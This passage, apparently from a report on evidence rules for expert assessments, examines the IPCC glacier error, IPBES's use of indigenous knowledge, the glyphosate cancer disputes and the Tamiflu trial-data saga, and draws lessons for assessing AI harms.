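Georg Kaser, an Austrian glaciologist and lead author of a different volume, says he also alerted the IPCC in 2006, outside the formal review. Murari Lal, an author of the Asia chapter, says Kaser's letter never arrived, according to press coverage quoted in Climate Audit's *Glaciers and Sunday in England* (2010). The public record of comments doesn't include letters, so outsiders can't check either account.

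The claim stayed in print for nearly three years. The Independent reported that senior IPCC figures at first rejected doubts about it. On 20 January 2010 the IPCC (2010) conceded that the authors had not properly applied its standards of evidence. It marked the paragraph as an error, and its *Errata* (2012) deleted a related bullet point from the report's technical summary.

Dutch politicians then asked how many other mistakes the report contained, partly because it had also put 55% of the Netherlands below sea level, when the true figure is 26%. The Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency reviewed the regional chapters and concluded that the report's key findings stood. The agency's director called the report "a formidable summary" but "not flawless" in Scientific American's *Few fishy facts found in climate report*.

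### Why a ban or more reviewers would not have been enough

The InterAcademy Council blamed the authors for not considering the comments carefully and the Review Editors for not making them do so. It also thought the authors had not evaluated their unpublished sources well enough. The rules of the time already required that evaluation, and it was the first safeguard to fail. Anyone who followed WWF's reference back to the 1999 study would have found no prediction for 2035, and being unable to obtain the study would have been a good reason to leave the date out.

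A ban on grey literature would have kept out the WWF citation, but perhaps not the paragraph, which had passed two rounds of review before the authors added the citation. It would also have excluded Kotlyakov's paper, which gave the correct year, 2350, but appeared in a series of technical documents rather than a journal. A ban would not prevent copying errors, because an author can miscopy a year from a journal just as easily. And the volume on impacts would have lost many of its sources on adaptation, since about two fifths of the references in its 2001 predecessor came from outside peer-reviewed journals.

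More reviewers would have given the same authors more comments to answer. The Asia chapter already had 1,553. At ten minutes each, one person would need about 260 hours, or more than six working weeks. A second reviewer who pointed out the contradiction Saltz had found might well have received the same reply.

The IPCC had glaciologists working on its physical science volume, and asking one of them to read two paragraphs would probably have helped more than recruiting another hundred volunteer reviewers. The InterAcademy Council recommended targeted efforts like this for important conclusions. Even then, someone would have needed the authority to hold back the paragraph until the authors had responded.

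### What changed after 2010

In March 2010, the UN Secretary-General and the IPCC's chair asked the InterAcademy Council to review the IPCC. The council found the IPCC's rules on grey literature adequate but poorly enforced. It recommended clearer guidance on judging such sources, a list of unacceptable ones, and flags in the report for sources that had not been peer-reviewed.

It proposed that Review Editors write a summary of the most important issues in reviewers' comments soon after the comments arrived. Authors would answer those issues in detail, reply briefly to other substantive comments, and ignore comments on style. Saltz's question would have had a good chance of reaching the summary. Under the existing system, it was mixed in with hundreds of requests for minor edits, such as adding a comma or deleting a line.

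Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 11–14 October 2010* (2010) describes the meeting in South Korea where the IPCC began to act on the review. The IPCC revised its procedures over the next three years and adopted the list of unacceptable sources. Many respondents to the council's questionnaire also wanted to exclude campaign groups' reports and companies' confidential data, but the IPCC didn't exclude them. WWF's report would still be admissible today if the IPCC's authors had checked it.

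The IPCC used to require a note beside each source that had not passed peer review, though authors seldom provided one. Its revised rules dropped this requirement and put all sources in one reference list. A note would have made little difference in 2007, because the paragraph openly cited WWF. The asterisk for company sources in the AI safety report is more useful, since readers can't always tell who employs a paper's authors.

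The procedures as amended in 2013 do not include the summary of important issues or the graded replies. They also let the bureau in charge of each volume choose its Review Editors, although the InterAcademy Council had warned that such an arrangement would prevent a truly independent review.

The IPCC's clearest improvement is a procedure for correcting errors. Anyone can report an error to the secretariat, which must tell them the outcome. If the authors deny the mistake, the case can go to a small review group and then to a committee of at least three experts who worked on neither the old report nor the current one. If the disagreement remains, the IPCC publishes a notice that the text is in dispute. The procedure covers only mistakes that the authors could have avoided at the time, so nobody can use it to reopen an argument on the basis of newer research. The deadlines in a disputed case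 add up to about eight months, which is tolerable for a climate assessment, but by then an annual report on AI would nearly have reached its next edition.

### Local knowledge in the biodiversity assessment

The IPCC's rule against privately communicated results excludes much of what people know about the places where they live. Herders and fishers seldom publish papers, and many communities pass on their knowledge by word of mouth. The InterAcademy Council noted that such knowledge could help judge which ways of adapting to climate change would work. IPBES, the body that assesses biodiversity for governments, has done much more than the IPCC to collect it.

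IPBES's 2019 global assessment, best known for its estimate that about a million species face extinction, drew on some 15,000 scientific and government sources and on indigenous and local knowledge. *Working with Indigenous and local knowledge (ILK) in large-scale ecological assessments* (McElwee and colleagues, 2020), written by a team that included several people who worked on the assessment, describes how it used that knowledge. The assessment's writers began with specific questions about indigenous peoples and local communities. They searched the published research, issued an online call for contributions, and discussed the work with community representatives at workshops and consultations. Some of the writers were responsible for tracking this knowledge across the chapters.

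At a dialogue workshop, participants can tell the writers that they have misunderstood a practice or asked the wrong question. A written call is cheaper and reaches more people, but it favours organisations that have internet access and staff and share a language with the secretariat.

Local knowledge is difficult to check because scientists usually can't repeat a community's observations. *Connecting Diverse Knowledge Systems for Enhanced Ecosystem Governance* (Tengö and colleagues, 2014) proposed an approach that influenced IPBES. Writers set scientific and local evidence side by side and judge each by the standards of the people who produced it. If satellite images and herders' observations both indicate that a pasture is deteriorating, the conclusion is stronger. If they disagree, the herders may be watching for a plant that the satellite can't distinguish. Much of the local knowledge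 in the 2019 IPBES assessment also came from published studies that had passed through ordinary academic checks.

IPBES found that indigenous peoples own, manage, use or occupy at least a quarter of the world's land, and that nature there is generally declining more slowly than elsewhere. It also reported that 72% of the indicators used by indigenous peoples and local communities showed nature getting worse. That result could not have come from satellites and species counts. The indicators were those that somebody had happened to document, not a random sample, so the result does not mean that 72% of nature is in decline.

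In *Bumping against the boundary* (2017), published before the global assessment, Löfmarck and Lidskog argued that IPBES had not overcome the divide between scientific and local knowledge. A common worry is that a practice loses its meaning when writers take it out of its setting and put it in a global table. Sceptics worry instead that outsiders can't tell whether a workshop participant speaks for a whole community or only part of it. McElwee and colleagues defend the effort to include local knowledge because it brought in evidence and questions the assessment would otherwise have lacked, though they acknowledge it takes time and money.

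The sceptics' concern is a good reason to record who took part and where each observation came from, but a weaker reason to exclude the knowledge, since a field study of one valley doesn't represent a continent either.

### Testimony about AI harms

People who report harm from an AI system are in some ways like IPBES's contributors. They have seen something firsthand that the experts haven't, and few will write a paper about it. Suppose an association of deaf people collects 40 accounts from members who applied for jobs through automated video interviews, answered in sign language, and were rejected by the system.

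The applicants are good witnesses to the questions they received, how the system handled their sign language and what was in the rejection letter. They can't know why the system rejected them or how many hearing applicants it rejected. An assessment body should accept their accounts as evidence of what happened to them and use other sources to establish the causes and the rejection rate.

The developer might reply that its tests found no difference between groups of applicants. The writers could compare the two kinds of evidence and ask whether anyone in the tests had used sign language. If no one had, the tests and the testimony don't conflict, and the association has found a gap in the tests that the company had missed. The UN panel on AI is allowed to consult outside experts only informally, but it could still hold a workshop with such a group and let its members correct the draft.

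The comparison with local knowledge is limited because people often have less time to observe an AI system. A herder who has watched one pasture for forty years can describe a trend that neighbours can confirm or dispute, but a job applicant may use a system once, and the developer may replace it the following month. Testimony about AI therefore needs a date, the product's name and, if possible, a saved copy of what appeared on screen. Witnesses may also need anonymity, for instance if they are still looking for work. A trusted intermediary could then check the originals and confirm how many separate people and systems they involve.

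The glacier error shows the risk of a different kind of submission, one that repeats a claim from elsewhere. WWF had repeated a prediction from the press and had not observed the glaciers vanishing or collected accounts from people living near them. If the deaf association's report also says that such systems reject 80% of disabled applicants, and cites a news story, the writers should trace that figure to its origin before using it, even if the association documented its own 40 cases carefully.

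## Glyphosate: two assessments with different rules of evidence

In 2015 two public bodies assessed whether the weedkiller glyphosate causes cancer, and they disagreed. In March the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, classified it as "probably carcinogenic to humans". In November the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which advises the European Union, concluded in *Glyphosate* that the weedkiller was "unlikely to pose a carcinogenic hazard".

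IARC uses only publicly available evidence, while EFSA also uses unpublished studies that manufacturers must submit. This difference explains part of their disagreement about glyphosate, but probably less than either side has suggested.

Glyphosate is the original active ingredient of Roundup, which the American company Monsanto introduced in 1974. Bayer, a German company, bought Monsanto in 2018 and has since faced tens of thousands of lawsuits from Roundup users with cancer.

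### IARC's rule

IARC's 17 experts worked for about a year and finished with an eight-day meeting. IARC says they reviewed about 1,000 studies. They graded each kind of evidence separately. IARC's *Q&A on Glyphosate* lists the grades as "limited" evidence of cancer in humans, "sufficient" evidence in laboratory animals and "strong" evidence of genotoxicity, which is damage to DNA. "Limited" means the experts saw a credible link but could not rule out chance or bias.

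Before a meeting, IARC announces the substances it will assess and calls for relevant data. Anyone can respond, including a manufacturer, but the experts can use a study only if it is publicly available. A company that wants its unpublished results considered must therefore make them public.

Companies may also send observers, as Monsanto did for the 2015 meeting. The chair can let observers speak, but they can't draft text or take part in the grading. A company can therefore point out a factual error without getting a say in the conclusion. This is more access than Bengio gave AI developers in 2024.

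IARC's rule kept out company documents, but its experts could still read about some company experiments in public sources. *Glyphosate and Glyphosate-Based Herbicides Cancer Hazard Assessment Protocol* (Lunn, Cuomo and colleagues, 2026) compares what each assessor could read and notes that IARC relied on public information from secondary sources. These sources included regulators' published summaries of some of the manufacturers' animal studies. In 2015 the toxicologist Helmut Greim and three co-authors also published tumour data from 14 rodent studies, but IARC's experts found too little detail on several of them to judge the results.

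### What EFSA could read

A manufacturer that wants to sell a pesticide in the EU has to pay for a set of safety tests and submit the reports. One member state, Germany for glyphosate, drafts an assessment, which EFSA and the other states review. The assessors also consider published research.

This system has advantages. Journals seldom want a study that found no effect in rats, but a regulator receives it anyway. Many of the tests also follow official guidelines, so a company can't skip one because the result might be unfavorable. Neither the AI safety report's team nor the UN panel can demand tests in this way.

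The disadvantage is that outsiders could not read most of the original reports, which manufacturers had submitted as confidential business information. Outsiders had to trust the regulators' summaries, which Lunn and colleagues describe as varying in detail. In *EFSA's (un-)scientific opinion*, the campaign group PAN Europe accused EFSA of copying the German assessment and the industry's dossier and of misinterpreting the tumour counts. Readers without the original reports had no good way to check the accusation about tumours.

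EU rules in force since March 2021 have reduced the problem. Companies must notify EFSA of the studies they commission for an application before the studies begin. EFSA publishes what it receives, apart from details it accepts as confidential. It can check a company's submission against the notifications and ask for anything missing.

### Benbrook's count

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) also uses manufacturers' unpublished studies, and in 2016 it judged glyphosate "not likely to be carcinogenic to humans". In *How did the US EPA and IARC reach diametrically opposed conclusions*, Benbrook (2019) counted the genotoxicity tests that the EPA and IARC each considered. Some used pure glyphosate, some used the weedkillers sold to customers, and a few used AMPA, a substance glyphosate breaks down into.

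The table groups Benbrook's counts by type of test. A micronucleus test checks cells for stray chromosome fragments, which are a sign of damage.

| Type of test | Company tests | Positive | Published tests | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutations in bacteria | 51 | 0 | 7 | 1 |
| Micronuclei in live mammals | 29 | 1 | 20 | 10 |
| Direct DNA damage | 2 | 0 | 68 | 59 |
| Other | 13 | 0 | 27 | 19 |
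| Total | 95 | 1 (1%) | 122 | 89 (73%) |

Companies and academics ran different kinds of tests. More than half of the company tests looked for mutations in bacteria, which glyphosate hardly ever causes. The EPA requires only one such test for an active ingredient, and Benbrook points out that the tests are cheap and that many of them added little except another negative result. Academics mostly looked for direct DNA damage, which companies rarely tested for.

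The choice of tests explains only about half of the gap. If each type of company test had come out positive as often as its published counterpart, about 33 of the 95 would have been positive, or 34%. That is well below 73% but far above the 1% that the companies reported. The estimate is rough because the rate for bacteria comes from only seven published tests.

Several things could account for the rest. Academics may not bother to publish negative results. Benbrook found 27 newer studies from 2015 to 2018, and all but one reported a positive result, which could reflect a strong effect, a preference for publishing positive results, or both. Companies sometimes report a response but classify the test as negative because the dose was excessive or had poisoned the cells in some other way. This can be good toxicology, but Benbrook could not find out how regulators decide when to accept such a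 classification.

Benbrook counted a test as positive if at least one dose produced a statistically significant response. This definition is fairly generous. If a harmless substance were tested at five doses, with the usual 5% threshold for each, about 23% of tests would be positive by chance. However, this can't explain a positive rate of 73%.

### How much the admission rules mattered

IARC's main tables covered 118 tests, 83 of them positive. The EPA cited only 51 of the 118 and gave little weight to 24 of those because they used commercial products. But the EPA's rules did not prevent it from using published work. It cited 40 of IARC's 54 tests on mammals or their cells, and only 11 of the other 64, which used organisms such as fish. So the EPA left out most of the 67 tests it didn't cite because it thought them less relevant to people.

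The admission rule had a much larger effect in the other direction. Benbrook found 109 company tests that the EPA considered and IARC did not, seven of them positive. These figures differ from the main count of 95 tests with one positive, perhaps because the two agencies classified tests differently. In both counts, nearly all the company results are negative.

If IARC had added the 95 company tests to its 118, the share of positive results would have fallen from 70% to 39% (84 out of 213). IARC's experts might still have called the evidence strong, because 51 negative tests on bacteria provide little evidence about damage in human cells. They also gave considerable weight to three studies of people exposed to the weedkiller, which more bacterial tests would not have contradicted.

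Benbrook has testified for people suing Monsanto, but anyone can check the counts, because the paper's supplementary tables list every test.

In a 2019 passage quoted by Bayer, the EPA called its own evaluation "more robust" because IARC had considered only published data. The EPA did have more of the companies' studies, but Benbrook's counts show that it also gave little or no weight to many published ones. Another reply, in FERN's *Untangling the cancer risks of glyphosate*, was that ordinary diets and heavier exposure are both relevant. EHN's *New analysis raises questions about EPA’s classification on glyphosate weed killer* reports that some of the EPA's own researchers and members of an expert panel it had convened also criticized the agency.

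### Other causes of the disagreement

A hazard assessment evaluates whether a substance can cause cancer at some dose, while a risk assessment estimates how likely that is at the doses people encounter. IARC assesses hazard. Kabat (2019) objects in *Who's Afraid of Roundup?* that IARC therefore counts evidence of cancer no matter how irrelevant it may be to real exposure.

The distinction explains much of the gap between IARC and the EPA, which limited its conclusion to doses relevant to people and concentrated on food. It explains less of the gap between IARC and EFSA, whose conclusion also concerned hazard and addressed almost the same question about cancer. In a reply to critics, EFSA acknowledged a strong link between the EU's cancer categories and IARC's, since the EU borrows IARC's definitions of "sufficient" and "limited" evidence.

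EFSA evaluated glyphosate alone, whereas IARC also considered the products that farmers spray. These products contain other chemicals, including some that help glyphosate enter cells, and several studies have found the products more toxic than glyphosate alone. GreenFacts reports that EFSA considered this difference in scope the main reason for the different results. But IARC rated the animal evidence "sufficient" based on studies of pure glyphosate, so the two bodies also disagreed about the substance itself.

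**Statistical judgement.** In a hypothetical study, researchers divide 200 mice into four equal groups and feed them no glyphosate, a low dose, a medium dose or a high dose. The numbers of mice with a rare tumour are 0, 0, 1 and 3. One analysis compares only the high-dose group with the untreated group. If the dose had no effect, the chance that all three tumours would fall in the high-dose group is about 12%, so most scientists would not call the difference significant. A trend test uses all four groups to check whether tumours become more common as the dose rises. If the dose had no effect, the chance of a trend at least this strong is about 2%.

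IARC gave weight to trends of this kind in mice. EFSA's reviewers gave more weight to the lack of significant differences between pairs of groups, and to other studies that did not show the same tumours. Comparing pairs can miss a real effect when tumours are rare, but researchers who run trend tests on dozens of tumour types will find a few significant results by chance.

The studies of farm workers also suggest that the rules for admitting evidence explain only part of the disagreement. Both bodies could read these public studies but disagreed about how much they showed. GMWatch reported that Kate Guyton, the IARC toxicologist responsible for the assessment, nevertheless told the BBC that the main difference was IARC's use of publicly available studies.

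### The missing results on farm workers

IARC's rule also excluded evidence in glyphosate's favour that did not come from a manufacturer. The Agricultural Health Study, run by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), has followed more than 54,000 licensed pesticide users in Iowa and North Carolina. By 2015 its researchers had newer, unpublished results showing no link between glyphosate and non-Hodgkin lymphoma, the blood cancer at the centre of the dispute.

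Aaron Blair, who chaired IARC's meeting, had worked on the study and knew its results. In 2017 Blair testified in a lawsuit against Monsanto that the results would have made a "probably carcinogenic" classification less likely, Reuters reported. If the experts had rated the human evidence "inadequate" instead of "limited", the usual category would have been "possibly carcinogenic", although the genotoxicity evidence might have kept glyphosate in the higher one.

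Leaving out the unpublished results was a serious drawback of applying the rule evenly. But an exception for results that the chair happened to know about would have made it hard to refuse one to a company with favourable data of its own. When Bengio made an exception for OpenAI's o3 results, outsiders could not check them either. The missing glyphosate results can't explain why IARC and EFSA disagreed, because those results were still unpublished when EFSA finished its assessment.

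In 2017, the NIH researchers reported no overall association between glyphosate and non-Hodgkin lymphoma, but some evidence of more acute myeloid leukaemia, another blood cancer, among the heaviest users. According to Gorge News Center's *The Truth about Glyphosate* (2026), a later analysis of more than 316,000 agricultural workers in France, Norway and the United States also found no overall association, although one subtype of lymphoma was slightly more common among long-term users.

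*Exposure to Glyphosate-Based Herbicides and Risk for Non-Hodgkin Lymphoma* (2019) combined the American cohort with five smaller studies, using the most heavily exposed groups where possible, and estimated a 41% higher risk. About 2 in 100 Americans develop this cancer during their lives, so a 41% increase would mean nearly 3 in 100 among the heaviest users. Later reviews were more cautious. In *Politicians Say Glyphosate Weedkiller Causes Cancer But Evidence Not Clear-Cut* (2026), David Eastmond, a toxicologist who served on a UN committee that thought glyphosate in food was unlikely to cause cancer, calls the overall picture "messy".

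### The ghostwritten review

In 2000 the journal *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology* published a review of glyphosate's safety by Gary Williams, Robert Kroes and Ian Munro. They concluded that Roundup posed no health risk to humans. The journal retracted the paper in late 2025, eight years after a lawsuit made Monsanto's internal emails public.

In one email, a Monsanto employee suggested saving money on a new paper by ghostwriting it. The company would write the paper, and outside scientists "would just edit & sign their names". The employee added that Monsanto had handled the 2000 review the same way.

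Retraction Watch's *Glyphosate safety article retracted eight years after Monsanto ghostwriting revealed in court* (2025) explains why the retraction took so long. Martin van den Berg, one of the journal's two chief editors, said nobody had complained directly until July 2025, when the researchers Alexander Kaurov and Naomi Oreskes asked for a retraction. They had found that the review was among the most cited 0.1% of papers on glyphosate, and that scientists and policymakers had kept citing it without criticism after 2017.

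Van den Berg gave two main reasons for the retraction. Monsanto's employees had apparently helped to write the paper without being named as authors, and its conclusions about cancer relied only on the company's unpublished studies, though other long-term studies already existed. Bayer replied that the acknowledgements mentioned Monsanto's scientists. But readers who see thanks for "scientific support" would not guess that those scientists had helped to write the paper.

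In 2026 a group of 66 scientists called on the journal to reverse its decision. *Retraction of the landmark glyphosate safety publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro*, by Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues, points out that van den Berg identified no error in the science. The missing studies belonged to Monsanto's competitors, so Monsanto could not share them, and the review had disclosed this. Williams's medical college had investigated the ghostwriting claim in 2017 and found no evidence for it. Ten of the 66 declared interests connected with glyphosate, such as employment, consulting or work on legal cases.

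Borgert and colleagues are right that a ghostwritten paper can be accurate. Greim's review of 14 rodent studies covered the ones missing in 2000 and also found no sign that glyphosate caused cancer. But his review is one of the 66, and one of its authors worked for Monsanto. Borgert and colleagues also cite a 2016 paper by four "independent" expert panels, again with Williams as lead author. The journal corrected that paper in 2018 because the authors had not fully disclosed Monsanto's involvement.

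Peer reviewers could not have been expected to catch any of this. They normally have to trust that the author list is accurate, and they could not have read the unpublished studies behind the 2000 review unless Monsanto had supplied them.

Publication is therefore a poor test of independence. A rule that admits only public documents would have admitted the ghostwritten review and excluded the original reports needed to check it. EFSA, which could read those reports, concluded in 2017 that its assessment would not have changed if the review had been ghostwritten. The retraction matters more to anyone who relied on the review as an independent summary.

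### The position in 2026

Regulators have mostly kept to their view. EFSA found no "critical areas of concern" in 2023, and the European Commission renewed glyphosate's approval until 2033. In the United States, the EPA withdrew a 2020 decision after losing a court case and is now reassessing the evidence.

In 2025, however, researchers led by Italy's Ramazzini Institute reported on more than 1,000 rats exposed to glyphosate or glyphosate products from before birth. They found more tumours, including leukaemia, even at a dose that regulators consider safe, according to EHN's *New study links common weed killer glyphosate to several cancers*.

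In November 2026, scientists at the US National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences (NIEHS), part of the NIH, released reviews of the human and animal evidence that are the closest thing to a test of the admission rules. Their animal review did not exclude manufacturers' confidential studies. Under the protocol by Lunn and colleagues, the team used descriptions of them published by regulators and others, and assessed whether each description gave enough detail to judge the study.

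The NIEHS team examined six cancer studies in mice and nine in rats, and found tumours related to treatment in several. It also found a positive association between glyphosate products and blood cancers in people. Truthout's *New Research Bolsters Evidence That Glyphosate Herbicide Can Cause Cancer* quotes the conclusion that glyphosate "may be a human carcinogen", though the effects were generally small and did not appear in every study.

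So assessors can include company studies and still come closer to IARC's view than to EFSA's. But the NIEHS team also had the Ramazzini results and other new research, so its conclusion can't show what IARC would have decided in 2015 with the companies' data. NIEHS's *Protocol Development* explains that the team had planned to grade the evidence but dropped that step and turned the work into journal papers. Its findings are therefore harder to compare with IARC's grades.

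Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, who once helped win a lawsuit over Roundup, requested the review. Bayer told reporters that the findings were preliminary because they had not been formally peer reviewed, according to Hindustan Times' *Bayer Clears Major Roundup Hurdle, but a New Study Raises Cancer Link*. That is a fair caution, but most of the company studies that regulators rely on were never peer reviewed by a journal either.

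The EPA's judgement now has greater legal importance. In June 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled by 7 to 2 that people can't use state law to sue Bayer for leaving a cancer warning off its labels, because the EPA had approved the labels without one. National Law Review's *Unpacking the Consequences of the Decision in Monsanto Company v. Durnell* (2026) notes that the EPA called glyphosate a possible human carcinogen in 1985, then dropped that classification after another animal study.

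For the new assessment, the EPA published a list of the research it had found and asked the public in August whether anything was missing. It expects to finish around the end of 2026. This time it plans to cover commercial products and people who use them at work, as well as residues in food, according to National Law Review's *EPA and HHS Announce New Scientific Partnership to Strengthen Glyphosate Review* (2026). If the EPA still disagrees with IARC, its choice of products and exposures will explain much less of the difference than in 2016.

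## Oseltamivir: reviewing all of a company's trials

Outsiders have had to judge glyphosate largely from regulators' summaries of the manufacturers' studies. For the flu drug oseltamivir, independent reviewers working for Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence, obtained the manufacturer's full trial reports, though it took them about four years.

The Swiss company Roche sells oseltamivir as Tamiflu. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it in 1999, and governments later stockpiled it for a flu pandemic. By the time swine flu broke out in 2009, the United States alone held nearly $1.5 billion worth, according to *The Imperative to Share Clinical Study Reports* (Doshi, Jefferson and Del Mar, 2012). American health officials said the drug would keep people out of hospital and save lives. The FDA had examined the trials behind these claims and concluded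 that they did not show that the drug reduced complications such as pneumonia, and it required the drug's label to say so.

### A comment from a paediatrician

Doshi and colleagues, who all worked on the Cochrane review, trace most of the optimistic claims to one 2003 paper by Kaiser and others. It pooled ten trials that Roche had run in the late 1990s and reported fewer complications and hospital admissions. Cochrane's 2008 review repeated the finding on complications.

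In 2009 Britain's National Institute for Health Research commissioned an update. Tom Jefferson, who led the review, told the team to expect "no new effectiveness data", as Doshi (2009) recalls in *Neuraminidase inhibitors*. Two days later Keiji Hayashi, a Japanese paediatrician, sent Cochrane a comment.

In a comment quoted in *Complications* (Cohen 2009), Hayashi pointed out that Cochrane's conclusion on complications came from the 2003 paper and not from its own analysis. Four of the 2003 paper's six authors were Roche employees, and a fifth was a paid consultant to the company. Only two of the ten trials had appeared as full journal articles. For the other eight, the paper cited conference papers, abstracts and, in one case, Roche's own files.

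By Hayashi's figures, the odds of a complication in the two published trials were 1.8 times as high on placebo as on oseltamivir, a difference that chance could explain. In the other eight trials, they were 4.4 times as high. So the evidence that the drug reduced complications came mostly from trials that outsiders could not read. Cochrane had repeated the pooled result without seeing the data behind it, much as the IPCC cited WWF on the Himalayan glaciers.

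The reviewers asked Roche for the data but did not get what they needed in time, so their 2009 update left out the unpublished trials, which were the majority. They concluded that nobody knew whether oseltamivir prevented complications. In *Ensuring safe and effective drugs* (2011), they called conclusions based only on published trials "wholly inadequate". They also cited a survey in which fewer than 10% of Cochrane reviews had included unpublished data, so the problem probably went well beyond flu.

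### Four years of requests

Roche first offered the data under an agreement that required the reviewers to keep both the data and the agreement itself secret. Signing would have prevented them from telling readers where their conclusions came from, and they refused. In December 2009 Roche publicly promised to provide "full study reports" on the ten trials within days. It then sent about 3,200 pages, which contained only parts of the reports.

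Doshi and colleagues list the reasons Roche gave over the next year and a half for not sending the rest. Roche questioned the reviewers' independence, cited patient confidentiality, and said checking detailed data was a job for regulators. In April 2011 it told the reviewers they already had all the detail they needed. Confidentiality was a fair concern, but Roche could have blacked out names and other identifying details.

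Regulators were also missing some of the data. A freedom of information request to the European Medicines Agency (EMA) in 2011 produced tens of thousands of pages, but the agency had never received full reports from Roche for at least 15 trials, apparently because it hadn't asked for them. Jefferson said in 2012 that data from 60% of the people in the late-stage treatment trials remained unpublished (quoted in CIDRAP's *Review renews questions about oseltamivir benefits*). The reviewers got reports covering Roche's whole trial programme in 2013.

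### What a full report contains

A clinical study report is a company's detailed account of a trial, written mainly for regulators. A journal article summarises the methods and results in a few pages, whereas the oseltamivir reports averaged about 1,300 pages and included the original plan, later changes to it, the intended statistical analysis, and long tables of results and side effects.

Researchers at IQWiG, the German institute that assesses medical treatments, checked whether full trial reports, journal articles and entries in public trial registers gave complete information on 12 items, such as how a trial assigned patients to treatments and what harms occurred. Full reports gave complete information for 90% of items and journal articles for 46%, according to *Access to regulatory data from the European Medicines Agency*. Register entries did so for 51%.

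With the oseltamivir reports, the Cochrane team could see what the placebos contained. They learned of serious side effects in trials whose published articles had reported none. They could also check how Roche had decided whether to record pneumonia as a complication of flu or as a side effect. Most importantly, they could work out how many trials existed, which they could not have learned from any set of journal articles.

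The reviewers stopped using journal articles as their main source and built their own list of trials from registers, regulators' archives and letters to manufacturers. They covered zanamivir, a similar drug from GlaxoSmithKline, in the same way. They first judged each trial's design and then analysed the trials with usable data, checking the companies' accounts against regulators' comments. The resulting review, *Neuraminidase inhibitors for preventing and treating influenza in healthy adults and children* (Jefferson, Jones and colleagues, 2014), used 107 full reports, and its final analysis included 20 oseltamivir trials with 9,623 participants.

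But full reports can't fix a badly run trial. In 11 of the oseltamivir studies, the placebo looked different from the drug, so some participants might have guessed which they were taking. The manufacturers had also sponsored every trial in the review. Roche could no longer select which results the reviewers saw, but it had still decided what to study.

### Two analyses of largely the same trials

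Jefferson and colleagues found that oseltamivir shortened adults' symptoms from 7 days to 6.3 days but had no significant effect on hospital admissions. For every 22 adults who took it as a treatment, one extra person vomited. People who took it to avoid catching flu were less likely to develop symptoms, but they had more headaches and psychiatric problems.

A year later, *Oseltamivir treatment for influenza in adults* (Dobson, Whitley and colleagues, 2015) reanalysed nine Roche trials with 4,328 patients. It used data on each patient, whereas the Cochrane team had worked from totals for each group, as NEJM Journal Watch points out.

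| Effect on adults with flu symptoms | Jefferson and colleagues | Dobson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Time until symptoms eased | 16.8 hours shorter | 17.8 hours shorter, or 25.2 hours in people with confirmed flu |
| Hospital admissions | No significant effect | Down from 1.7% to 0.6% in people with confirmed flu |
| Nausea | Up 3.7 percentage points | Up 3.7 percentage points |
| Vomiting | Up 4.6 percentage points | Up 4.7 percentage points |
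| Psychiatric problems | More at the higher dose, in two trials | No effect found |

Roche paid for the reanalysis through an unrestricted grant to a foundation, the Multiparty Group for Advice on Science. The paper's acknowledgements, reproduced in CEBM (2015), disclose this and state that neither Roche nor the foundation had a role in the analysis. Many doctors will read only the abstract, which names only the foundation as the funder. The Cochrane reviewers had a different kind of stake, because they had been arguing with Roche in public for years. But when the two teams counted the same people, they got almost the same effect on symptoms, so neither team's interests seem to have distorted that figure much.

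Dobson's and Jefferson's teams disagree mainly about hospital admissions, partly because they differ on whom to count. Dobson's team concentrated on people with confirmed flu because an antiviral drug can't be expected to help anyone else. Jefferson's team counted everyone who entered the trials. Doctors who prescribe oseltamivir often don't know whether the patient has flu, so the figure for everyone is closer to what happens in practice. Even that figure may be too favourable, because the proportion of patients who had flu was higher in the trials than it would be in most ordinary clinics.

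The two results on admissions also conflict less than they appear to. About two thirds of the people in Roche's trials had confirmed flu. If the drug cut admissions by 1.1 percentage points among them and had no effect on the rest, the reduction across all participants would be about 0.7 points. The Cochrane review's margin of error includes a reduction of that size.

One objection to counting only confirmed cases, though, is that the drug itself may have affected who counted as infected. Roche's trials could confirm flu either by growing the virus or by finding a fourfold rise in antibodies, and Jefferson and colleagues found that fewer people on the drug had this rise.

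Suppose 1,000 people take the drug and 1,000 take placebo. In each group 700 have flu, and 14 of those 700 (2%) go to hospital. The tests identify all 700 on placebo but miss 50 of those on the drug. If the 50 are typical, they include one hospital patient, and the rate among the rest is still 2% (13 out of 650). If the 50 include four hospital patients, the rate among the rest falls to 1.5% (10 out of 650), and the drug seems to prevent admissions although it has prevented none. If the missed cases were unusually mild, the drug would look worse than it is.

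Later trials have weakened the evidence that oseltamivir reduces hospital admissions. *Evaluation of Oseltamivir Used to Prevent Hospitalization in Outpatients With Influenza* (Hanula, Bortolussi-Courval and colleagues, 2023) combined 15 trials with 6,166 infected patients, eight of them from unpublished Roche reports that the *BMJ* had put online. The risk of admission was 21% lower on the drug, but the margin of error ran from a 52% reduction to a 29% increase. In the Roche trials alone, the drug halved admissions among infected patients. When Hanula's team counted everyone in those trials, infected or not, the reduction was 32%, and chance could explain it. The estimated benefit shrank as trials by other sponsors accumulated.

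Critics also complained that the Cochrane review used only randomised trials. Nature News' *Tamiflu report comes under fire* cites an observational study of 30,000 hospital patients in which drugs of this class reduced deaths by 25%. The randomised trials were too small to show much about deaths. But in an observational study doctors decide who gets the drug, and their choices may depend on how ill the patients are. Patients who die soon after arrival also have less chance to receive it.

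The randomised trial REMAP-CAP has since tested oseltamivir in critically ill patients. Within 90 days, 13.7% of those given no antiviral died, compared with 19.8% of those given the drug for five days and 19.4% of those given it for ten. The trial stopped recruiting patients for the drug. These figures come from Trust the Evidence's *Leading you up the Garden Path* (2026), a series by two of the Cochrane reviewers. Chance could explain the gap in the raw counts, but the trial's adjusted analysis put the probability of harm at about 98%. Many patients got the drug late, so the result is weaker evidence about early treatment.

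The UK Health Security Agency still recommends oseltamivir as the first treatment for severe flu, and another trial in hospital patients is under way. According to Trust the Evidence, the agency's October 2026 guidance cites the reanalysis by Dobson's team as "key evidence" but leaves out the Cochrane review.

### Why sponsored studies look better

Oseltamivir is only one drug, and a critic could have picked it because its story was bad. A separate Cochrane review, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), looked for a general pattern in 75 papers that each compared company-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies that had other sponsors. The papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

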